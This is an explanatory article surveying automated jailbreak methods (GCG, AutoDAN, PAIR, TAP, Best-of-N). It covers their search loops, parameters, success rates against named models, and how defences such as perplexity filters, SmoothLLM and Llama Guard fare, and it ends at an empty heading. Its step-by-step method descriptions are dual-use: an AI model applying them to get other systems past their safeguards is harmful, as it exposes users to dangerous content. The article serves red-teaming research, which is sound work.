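# Automated jailbreaking with language models as attackers: PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N

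## From hand-written jailbreaks to automated search

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give a harmful answer that its safety training should have prevented. People wrote the early ones by hand and shared them online. Automated jailbreaking uses a program instead, often one in which a second language model does some or all of the writing. Companies and researchers run such programs for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before malicious users do, but the programs would work just as well for those users.

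Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as large language models, networks that learn to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text. The collection includes plenty of harmful material, and predicting text does not teach a model to withhold any of it. So developers give the model safety training, which uses people's preferences between possible answers, and sometimes feedback from other models, to teach it to refuse certain kinds of request. Safety training makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests that look like the ones in the training data, but it does not delete what the model knows, so requests that look different may still get harmful answers.

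Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. The model has also learned to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict with refusal, for instance by getting the model to open its answer in a way that makes a refusal an odd continuation. The second is mismatched generalization. The original training covers far more kinds of input than the safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding or format but fail to refuse it. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Both models are now outdated, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still builds on the explanation and attributes mismatched generalization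 to safety training on relatively little data.

### Why hand-writing scales badly

The best-known hand-written jailbreak, DAN (for "Do Anything Now"), dates from 2022 and asks the model to play an assistant with no restrictions. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They came from 803 accounts, 79% of which shared a jailbreak only once.

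Five of these prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the collected prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But the update was fairly easy to get around. When Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, their success rate rose from 48% back up to 86%. A program can make changes like these, which are tedious to make by hand because a person has to edit each prompt separately and do it again after the next update.

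Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) observed in *HarmBench* that developers also relied on people to red-team their models, and that people cannot cover the range of situations a deployed model will encounter.

### The loop

Automated methods share a simple loop: produce a prompt, send it to the model under attack, and judge the reply. If the reply is not a success, try again. The model under attack is the target, and each prompt sent to it is one query. The judge is whatever decides that a response counts as a successful jailbreak, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model (and judges make mistakes). Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, wrote the whole task in one line. Given a harmful request G, find a prompt P such that

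JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer, according to the judge. Mazeika and colleagues define the ASR for a single request as the average of c(f(x)) over the test prompts x, where f(x) is the target's reply and c is 1 if the judge counts that reply as a success and 0 otherwise. When each request has one test prompt, averaging this value over all requests gives the share of requests that succeeded.

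An ASR also depends on what the attacker asked for, so researchers reuse fixed sets of requests:

- AdvBench has 500 harmful instructions, plus 500 harmful strings for the target to reproduce word for word.
- JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic.
- HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 400 in text alone and 110 that come with an image.

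The attacker's access to the target matters as much. A black-box attacker sees only the target's replies, as anyone typing into a chat window does. A white-box attacker also uses the target's weights or gradients. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) lists computing gradients, editing parameters and changing the network's internal activity while it runs as examples of what this access allows. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) puts a gray-box class between the two, for attackers who can see the probabilities the target assigns to its words but not its weights or gradients.

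### A language model that writes the questions

Before ChatGPT existed, Perez, Huang and colleagues ran this loop with a language model, the attacker, writing the prompts in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their target was a chatbot that DeepMind had made by prompting Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with a hand-written description of a conversation. The attacker was also Gopher, but with a different prompt. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher that the researchers had trained on human-labelled conversations to detect offensive replies.

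Perez and colleagues tried four ways of getting the attacker model to write the kind of questions that open a chat.

Zero-shot generation is the simplest method. The researchers gave the model the heading of a numbered list of questions and had it continue the list repeatedly until they had half a million different questions. Although nothing in this procedure was designed to provoke offensive replies, the chatbot gave them to 3.7% of the questions (18,444 cases).

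Stochastic few-shot generation uses those results to generate new questions. Before writing each one, the attacker model saw five earlier questions as examples. The researchers drew the examples at random but strongly favoured questions that had worked. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. The method raised the share of offensive replies, while the questions stayed about as varied as before.

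Supervised learning changes the model itself. Perez and colleagues trained Gopher on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would write more questions like them. They went through the data only once, to keep the model from memorizing a few of them. The resulting questions drew offensive replies about as often as the few-shot method's but were less varied.

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model on the outcomes of its own questions. Perez and colleagues started with the model that supervised learning had produced. It wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and the attacker received a reward of −log(1 − r), where r is the probability the judge assigned to the reply being offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when r is 50% and 4.6 when r is 99%. An output without a question mark received −3. On its own, this kind of training tends to collapse onto a single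 high-scoring output, so the researchers added a KL penalty, which grows as the model's next-word predictions drift from those it started with. A weight α between 0 and 1 set how much the penalty counted against the reward.

With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset, and they drew offensive replies about as often. With α at 0.3, the chatbot replied offensively more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". During training, the attacker model had converged on variations of one question, which asked the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it.

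The reinforcement learning reward depends on the reply and includes nothing for novelty, so once one kind of question works, the best policy is to keep asking it. Only the KL penalty counteracts this, by keeping the model near a less effective starting point. Reinforcement learning therefore produces more difficult but less diverse questions. Diversity matters more to a developer looking for unknown faults, while someone modelling a determined attacker wants the question that works. None of zero-shot, few-shot, reinforcement learning and the human adversaries beats another on both diversity and difficulty.

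The 40% also needs a caveat, because the judge that scored the final questions had also supplied the reward. The reward therefore pushed the attacker model to exploit any mistakes the judge made. Mazeika and colleagues later warned against evaluating an attack on the measure it optimizes.

The approach clearly worked for finding faults. Of the 100 noun phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human-written dataset. One offensive joke among the replies appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, and a developer could remove those copies. The same half a million questions also drew 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data.

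Perez and colleagues were looking for failures in general, so any offensive reply to any question counted. A jailbreaking method instead holds a chosen harmful request fixed and searches for a wording that gets it answered. The target Perez and colleagues used was a prompted language model without safety training, so there was no refusal to get past. The 3.7% and the 40% are shares of questions, so neither is an ASR.

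### GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that made such a search work reliably. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). It searches for a suffix that makes the target begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request, rather than one that produces any particular harmful text, on the theory that a model that starts this way will usually continue.

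GCG is a white-box attack. At each step, it uses the target's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens at each position in the suffix would most raise the probability of the agreeable opening. It then tests 512 of these replacements, chosen at random, on the target and keeps the best. Over 500 steps, this adds up to the roughly 256,000 queries per request that *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) gives for GCG.

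GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 AdvBench requests against Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 against Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models from 2023, when it searched for a separate suffix for each request. Suffixes found on open models also worked on some closed ones. At least one of several suffixes worked for 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2.

GCG's search doesn't require suffixes to make sense, so they are mostly gibberish, which makes the attack easy to detect. The suffixes have high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity input stops many of them.

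### AutoDAN

Writing jailbreaks by hand does not scale, and GCG, which does, produces text that reads like gibberish. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tried to produce readable jailbreaks at scale with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate prompts, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the better ones.

1. Take one hand-written jailbreak of the DAN type and have GPT-4 rewrite it many times at the same length. The versions form the first population.
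2. Score each version by its fitness, which is the log-probability that the target will begin its reply with an affirmative opening. This is GCG's objective again.
3. Improve the wording. Each word gets the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averaged again with its score from the previous round so that one odd result does not count for too much. High-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.
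4. After five rounds of that, recombine whole sentences. The best tenth of the population passes through untouched. The algorithm draws parents for the rest at random, favouring high fitness, and half the time a pair of parents exchanges sentences at up to five points (the crossover).
5. Now and then, with a probability of 1% per prompt, GPT-4 rewrites one of the offspring. This is the mutation.
6. Stop when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or after 100 iterations.

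In step 4, a prompt's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e raised to its fitness. Fitness is the logarithm of the probability of the affirmative opening, so a prompt twice as likely to get that opening is twice as likely to be picked.

AutoDAN computes no gradients, but it needs the probability the target model assigns to a particular string of words. An ordinary chat window does not provide this, so the attacker has to run the target model themselves. Liu and colleagues call their setting white-box, and so does *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, although by that paper's definitions the fitness score alone would need only gray-box access.

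The main experiment used 520 AdvBench requests and two judges. The first looked for refusal phrases and counted a reply without any as a success. The second was GPT-4, which had to say whether the reply really answered the request. ASR in percent:

| Target | Hand-written start (phrases) | GCG (phrases) | GCG (GPT-4) | AutoDAN (phrases) | AutoDAN (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 34.2 | 97.1 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 91.7 |
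| Guanaco-7B | 36.2 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 93.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.3 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 60.8 | 65.6 |

AutoDAN had little room to improve on GCG on the two weaker models, and GCG scored higher on Guanaco when GPT-4 was the judge. AutoDAN outperformed GCG on Llama-2, but Liu and colleagues ran that test without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. They report that AutoDAN does poorly against Llama-2 when a robust system prompt is in place.

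AutoDAN's clearer advantage over GCG was that its prompts were more readable. On Llama-2, they had a perplexity of about 54, compared with more than 1,000 for GCG's, and a perplexity filter that made GCG much less effective didn't change AutoDAN's results. AutoDAN's prompts also transferred better to GPT-3.5. Those written against Llama-2 worked for 66% of requests and those written against Vicuna for 71%, compared with 17% and 7% for GCG's. Neither method reached 1% on GPT-4.

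Liu and colleagues tested on Llama-2 how much of this result came from the algorithm and how much from the human prompt it started from. A basic genetic algorithm that started from a generic instruction reached 27%. Starting from the hand-written DAN prompt raised this to 42%, having GPT-4 do the rewriting raised it to 56%, and the word-level search of step 3 added the last few points. So the hand-written text and the language model's rewriting each contributed roughly 15 points, and the automatic search still relied on an idea that a person had supplied.

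(A different method from the same month has the same name. The AutoDAN of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, is a gradient-based white-box attack that writes a readable suffix from nothing, one token at a time, weighing at each token how well it serves the attack against how natural it sounds.)

PAIR, also released that October, needs only the target's replies, which its attacker model reads to revise the prompt. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is also black-box but doesn't need a hand-written starting point. Its attacker model tries its own ideas, a second model scores the replies, and a third compares weaker attempts with stronger ones and saves the difference as a strategy for later requests. It reached an attack success rate of 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. According to *SoK*, a survey from May 2026, most jailbreak attacks are now black-box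 but still rely heavily on strategies that people designed, and their prompts keep repeating the same patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

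## How PAIR and TAP refine a prompt

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao and colleagues released in October 2023, has an attacker model revise its prompt after each failed attempt, much as a person would. Later that year, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which follows several lines of attack at once and drops the poor ones. Researchers still compare new attacks with both methods; *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), for example, runs them with their original search settings.

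### One stream of PAIR

Before the search starts, PAIR gives the attacker model a system prompt that states the harmful request, explains the task and includes a few worked examples. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of it, built around role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The search then repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt, along with a short assessment of why the last attempt failed and what to change.
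2. The target replies to the candidate. It sees only this one prompt, as if each attempt opened a new conversation.
3. The judge looks at the prompt and the reply. If it counts them as a jailbreak, PAIR returns the prompt and stops.
4. Otherwise PAIR adds the prompt, the reply and the judge's score to the attacker model's conversation history, and the attacker model goes back to step 1.

Only the attacker model sees the history of earlier attempts, so the target cannot take into account that the same user has just tried five other versions of the request. Because the target responds without that history, a successful prompt works by itself, and anyone can paste it into a new chat.

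Unlike Perez and colleagues' reinforcement learning, PAIR doesn't train the attacker model. Anything the attacker learns about a target is held only in the conversation history, which PAIR discards when it moves to the next request.

Chao and colleagues ran many of these streams side by side, each with its own history. With N streams of at most K steps, a request takes at most N × K queries. A few long streams suit requests that need a lot of revision, while many short ones cover a wider range of opening ideas. They settled on 30 streams of 3 steps, or at most 90 queries.

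### PAIR's original results

The main experiment used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. The attacker model was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with little safety training, and the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that rarely misclassified a harmless reply as a jailbreak. The targets date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are out of date. For comparison, Chao and colleagues also tried ten popular jailbreak templates that people had shared online.

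| Target | PAIR, ASR (%) | PAIR, queries per success | Hand-written templates, average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 10.0 | 56 |
| Gemini Pro | 73 | 23.5 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 33.0 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 | 56.0 | 0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3 | 13.7 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | – | 0 |

The comparison with the templates favours PAIR because PAIR got up to 90 tries per request and each template got only one. PAIR mostly failed on Llama-2 and the Claude models, which Chao and colleagues attribute to those models' extensive safety training.

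The query counts cover only the requests on which PAIR succeeded, so they understate the average number of queries per request. A failed request uses all 90 queries. With failures included, the average is about 20 queries per request on Vicuna (0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 90) and about 58 on GPT-4, still far fewer than GCG's 256,000. An attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average, cost less than three cents and needed no graphics processor, while GCG needed 1.8 hours on a data-center one.

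### Refinement or fresh attempts?

To choose the depth, Chao and colleagues ran streams for up to 12 steps and recorded when they succeeded. Most successes came at the first or second step, and further steps added less and less. Beyond 50 steps, performance got worse because the attacker model kept repeating itself.

At the first step the attacker model has not yet seen any reply, so a success there cannot come from refinement. PAIR both refines prompts and makes 30 separate attempts at a good opening prompt, and the early successes suggest that much of its effectiveness comes from those separate attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that successes against recent Claude models still cluster in the first one or two steps.

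The attacker's system prompt also matters. With Vicuna as the target, the ASR was 93% with the full system prompt, 87% without the instruction to assess earlier attempts and 76% without the examples. The 93% seems to come from the same set-up that scored 88% in the main experiment, so two runs can differ by about five points, and the six-point drop from removing the assessment could easily be chance. The 17-point drop from removing the examples is less likely to be. Of the three versions of the prompt, role-play did best by far and on its own found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks for Vicuna. PAIR therefore depends on ideas that people supplied, as AutoDAN did when it started from the DAN prompt.

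Chao and colleagues also tested different attacker models against Vicuna. Mixtral had a success rate of 88%, and Vicuna attacking itself reached 78%. They were surprised that GPT-3.5, which they list as the largest of the three, reached only 69% and needed almost three times as many queries per success as Mixtral. They suggested that GPT-3.5's safety training makes it worse at writing jailbreaks. They also suggested that open models have an advantage because researchers can write the first few characters of the output themselves, which keeps it in the format PAIR needs.

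In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the first of these problems by fine-tuning 22 open models to stop refusing. They then ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. An attacker model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. GPT-3.5 therefore probably did poorly as an attacker because of its refusals, not because weaker models make better attackers.

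### Transfer and early defences

Some of PAIR's prompts also worked on models other than the one it had attacked. Of the prompts that succeeded on GPT-4, 71% worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Gemini Pro, but no more than 2% worked on Llama-2 or either Claude model. Of the prompts PAIR found on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5, where 57% of its prompts worked, compared with 52% of PAIR's. Chao and colleagues think PAIR's prompts usually transfer better because they work through their meaning, and models trained on similar data share weaknesses to prompts of that kind.

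They tried two defences. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and bases its answer on how the target responds to the copies. The other was a perplexity filter, which blocks gibberish. PAIR's ASR in percent:

| Target | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 39 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 25 | 40 |
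| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 | 0 | 3 |

GCG's success rate fell much more. On Vicuna it dropped from 56% to 5% with SmoothLLM and to 3% with the filter. PAIR's prompts are ordinary readable text, which probably explains why the filter let most of them through on Vicuna and GPT-4, but it doesn't explain the large drop on GPT-3.5.

Both tests were static. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on undefended models, then replayed the prompts it found against defended ones. A real attacker would run PAIR on the defended system, so the attacker model could learn from that system's replies. The static tests may therefore make SmoothLLM in particular look more effective than it is.

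### TAP adds branching and pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues found two inefficiencies in PAIR. Every stream starts from the same history, so many of the first prompts use nearly the same strategy. Most of the attacker model's prompts also asked for something other than the original request, so even a full answer would not have been a jailbreak.

TAP grows a tree of prompts, starting from the harmful request at the root. The judge, GPT-4 in the main experiments, has two jobs, since it checks prompts before they go out and also scores the replies. Each round goes like this:

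1. Branch. For every prompt still in the tree's last layer, the attacker model writes several revisions. Each one carries the history of its own branch.
2. Prune for topic. The judge checks whether each revision still asks for the same information as the original request, and TAP deletes those that don't.
3. Query. TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
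4. Prune for score. If too many prompts are left, TAP keeps only the ones with the highest scores.

The paper illustrates the topic check with a request for how to cut down a stop sign. A prompt asking how a criminal would cut one down is on topic because it seeks the same information, while a prompt about fixing a fallen stop sign is off topic, and the target could answer it fully without revealing anything it should have withheld. TAP makes this check before sending the prompt to the target, so an off-topic prompt uses a call to the judge but no query to the target.

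Mehrotra and colleagues set the branching factor to 4, the width (the maximum number of prompts that survive a round) to 10 and the depth to 10 rounds. The first round produces 4 prompts from the root, and all of them can survive. The second produces up to 16, of which at most 10 survive. From the third round on, 10 survivors produce 40 new prompts, of which at most 10 survive. If the topic check rejects half of the 40, the target receives 20 queries and TAP then discards the 10 worst.

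Ten rounds take at most 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues give a simpler upper limit of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400. The average was below 30 for most targets because the search stops at the first success.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed et al., 2026) describes TAP as a beam search, which extends a fixed number of the best candidates at every step. A single PAIR stream is the special case of TAP with a branching factor of 1 and no pruning.

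### TAP against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues compared PAIR and TAP on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge for both. They also labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. The target models they tested are now out of date.

| Target | PAIR, ASR by GPT-4 (%) | TAP, ASR by GPT-4 (%) | PAIR, ASR by people (%) | TAP, ASR by people (%) | PAIR, mean queries | TAP, mean queries |
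|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94 | 98 | 82 | 84 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 76 | 68 | 80 | 37.7 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 74 | 39.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44 | 84 | 58 | 76 | 47.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 94 | 62 | 88 | 40.3 | 16.2 |
| PaLM-2 | 86 | 98 | 62 | 70 | 27.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81 | 96 | 62 | 76 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
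| Claude 3 Opus | 24 | 60 | 22 | 42 | 55.0 | 116.2 |

TAP beat PAIR on every target, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. GPT-4 both guided the search and scored the outcome, the same circularity that affected Perez and colleagues' 40%. With human labels, most of the gaps shrank. TAP's lead fell from 30 points to 14 on GPT-4 and from 40 to 18 on GPT-4 Turbo, but rose from 16 to 26 on GPT-4o.

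The two methods may also have had different query limits. PAIR never succeeded on Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60 queries there, which suggests that it stopped at 60 in these tests, while TAP could continue into the hundreds. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP used about twice as many queries as PAIR, so part of its lead may come from searching longer. This explanation is weaker for the GPT models, where TAP did better with fewer queries on average.

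*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) limited both methods to 100 queries per request. Across five targets, TAP's attack success rate averaged 70.3% and PAIR's 60.8%, and TAP led on four of the five. But PAIR ran as a single stream of up to 100 steps instead of many short streams. Chao and colleagues had found that very long streams get stuck in loops, so the comparison probably understates PAIR's performance.

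### What each addition contributes

Mehrotra and colleagues took TAP apart on GPT-4 Turbo, using the same 50 requests and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Version | ASR (%) | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84 | 22.5 |
| Without the topic check | 72 | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48 | 33.1 |

A version of TAP without branching makes far fewer queries per run, so it was run up to 40 times per request and counted as successful if any run succeeded. It still did much worse than a single run with branching.

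Removing the topic check more than doubled the number of queries and also lowered the ASR. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the lower ASR to off-topic prompts competing for the ten places at the end of each round, where they can push out all the on-topic ones. They also found that an off-topic prompt in the history makes the next one more likely to be off topic.

The 1-to-10 scoring in the last step seems to matter less. When the judge gave only a yes or no, TAP reached 86% with about the same number of queries. All failed prompts then tie, and TAP chooses arbitrarily which ten to keep, so ranking the failures apparently helped little on this target.

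A bad judge, on the other hand, makes the search much less effective. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the judge, TAP's attack success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. GPT-3.5 often mistook failed jailbreaks for successful ones, so TAP stopped early, after 4.4 queries on average.

Mehrotra and colleagues also tested both attacks on models protected by Llama Guard, which replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a refusal. Unlike the static tests in the PAIR paper, these tests ran each attack's search against the protected system. TAP still had a success rate of 84% on GPT-4 and 80% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 39% and 22% for PAIR. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded 96% of the time but needed 50 queries on average, up from 16 without Llama Guard.

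Against Claude 3 Opus, PAIR scored 48% with Llama Guard in place and 24% without it. A filter that can only turn answers into refusals shouldn't help an attacker, so the difference shows how much results on 50 requests can vary.

TAP found more jailbreaks than PAIR, but they were no more likely to transfer to other models. Of the 42 jailbreaks TAP found on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, as did 18 of PAIR's 22, just over 80% in both cases. On Claude 3 Opus, 6 of TAP's and 7 of PAIR's worked, and none from either method worked on Llama-2. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that PAIR succeeds mainly on requests that are easy to jailbreak on any model, which would raise its transfer rate.

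### Why PAIR's rates differ between the papers

PAIR's attack success rate on GPT-4 is 48% in its own paper and 60% in the TAP paper, which tested it under different conditions. The PAIR paper used JailbreakBench requests, with Mixtral as the attacker model and Llama Guard as the judge, while the TAP paper used AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge.

The two papers also tested different versions of GPT-4. Chao and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024, while Mehrotra and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Mehrotra and colleagues also tested PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 and measured 44%, close to Chao and colleagues' 48%. In a second test by Chao and colleagues, with 50 AdvBench requests and Vicuna as the attacker model, PAIR reached 62% on GPT-4, close to Mehrotra and colleagues' 60%. With so many differences,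 either match could be luck, but the papers don't seem to contradict each other. Mehrotra and colleagues add that the attacker model's output is random and that companies change their models over time.

The query counts aren't directly comparable either, because the 23.7 queries that Chao and colleagues report for GPT-4 cover only successful attacks, while the 39.6 in TAP's paper cover every request.

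Changing only the attacker model can change the result more than any of this. Morasso and colleagues ran TAP with five attacker models against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, and kept the requests and the judge fixed. The ASR ranged from 41% with Granite 4.0 H Tiny, a small model from IBM, to 94% with Kimi K2.5. The attacker's size did not predict the ASR well, since the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 reached 89% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 only 58%. Of the 50 requests, Morasso and colleagues mention only one that Llama consistently refused to work on, so refusals probably explain little of that gap. The trend that Panfilov and colleagues found is an average over many attacker-target pairs, and it can be far off for any single pair.

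## How Best-of-N works and why it scales

Most of PAIR's successes came at its first or second step, before the attacker model had learned much from the target's replies. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, left the learning out altogether. Their method keeps the wording of the harmful request and changes only how it looks or sounds:

1. Apply a random mix of augmentations to the request. An augmentation is a change of form, such as odd capitalization, that leaves the meaning readable.
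2. Send the result to the target.
3. Have a judge read the reply, and stop if it is harmful.
4. Otherwise go back to the original request and try again, up to N times.

Best-of-N needs no attacker model. A short program alters the prompt, and each attempt is independent of the others, so an attacker can send many queries at once. The attack is black-box and works on any kind of input that a program can distort.

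For text, the program shuffles characters, capitalizes letters at random and alters individual characters. For images, it draws the request as text and varies the font, size, colour, position and background. For audio, it changes the speed, pitch and volume of a spoken request and adds noise, music or other speech.

### Results on models from 2024

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o was the judge, and the researchers then read every reply it had flagged and removed the false hits. They counted any information relevant to the harmful request as a success, even if it was incomplete, although they describe most of the successes as comprehensive. The targets are now outdated. ASR in percent, with N = 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio:

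| Target | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |
| Llama 8B | 94 | – | – |
| Llama 8B with circuit breakers | 52 | – | – |

When the researchers sent each request once, with no augmentation, the ASR was 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The circuit-breaker defence trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. This greatly lowered the ASR, but Best-of-N still succeeded on more than half of the requests. It succeeded on 67% of requests against Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences, after the researchers tuned Cygnet's system prompt.

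Best-of-N also worked well on a small budget. At N = 100, the ASR was 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the whole run cost $9. Jailbreaks tended to take more attempts on the Gemini models, where only 22–30% of those eventually found came in the first 100 attempts, compared with 53–71% on the Claude and GPT models.

### What the augmentations add

A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so an attacker could send the same plain request repeatedly and hope for an unusual reply. Hughes and colleagues compared this with Best-of-N at N = 500 and a temperature of 1. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, Best-of-N had a success rate of 24%, about 3.5 times that of plain repetition. The paper also reports 56% for GPT-4o (22 times the rate of repetition) and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.5 times), but the figures for these two models are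 probably swapped, because GPT-4o had the higher success rate at both N = 100 and N = 10,000.

At a temperature of 0, the model picks the most likely word each time, so repeating the plain request hardly helped. Best-of-N still worked, though its attack success rate on text fell by between 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so on most models the variety in responses came mainly from the augmentations.

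No particular augmentation seems to explain the attack's success. The researchers found no significant link between the changes that worked and the content of the request. When they asked the target models to describe successful and failed prompts, the descriptions did not distinguish the two. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization. If safety training included few scrambled requests, the chance of a refusal could vary erratically from one scrambled version to the next, and enough random draws would find a version that the model is unlikely to refuse.

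The successes are also hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again 100 times at temperature 1, the prompts worked between 15% of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 46% of the time (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). This is partly because the search stops at the first prompt that gets a harmful reply, even if that prompt usually fails. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing.

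Best-of-N also combines well with other attacks. Putting a long series of made-up examples of compliance before each request cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

### The fitted law

The ASR rises with N along a fairly regular curve. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where the logarithm is natural, a sets the level of the curve and b sets how fast the attack improves with more attempts. This is a power law: multiplying N by some factor always shrinks −log(ASR) by the same proportion. The value of b was similar for many of the models, while a varied widely.

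The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are enough to illustrate the power law, though not to reproduce the paper's own fit. At N = 100 the ASR is 41%, so −log(ASR) is 0.89. At N = 10,000 the ASR is 78%, so −log(ASR) is 0.25. A hundredfold increase in N therefore divided −log(ASR) by about 3.6, so b is log(3.6)/log(100), or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase multiplies −log(ASR) by 10^(−0.28), or 0.53, which implies a value of 0.47 at N = 1,000 and an ASR of about 62%.

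The same calculation gives about 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at N = 500 and, using GPT-4o's two figures, about 69% for GPT-4o. The paper reports nearly the same numbers with the names switched, 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for GPT-4o, which is further evidence of a mix-up.

Hughes and colleagues tested how well the law forecasts ASR by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the ASR at 7,200 or 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average across models and input types, and were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASR.

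If a defence doubles a and leaves the exponent b at 0.28, an attacker can cancel it out with about 12 times as many attempts. A defence that lowers b helps more as N grows. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Hughes wrote that circuit breakers changed the exponent a bit, but earlier work on training models against attacks with many examples had not. He expected classifiers that screen inputs and outputs to change it much more, but had not tested this.

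### Why a power law appears

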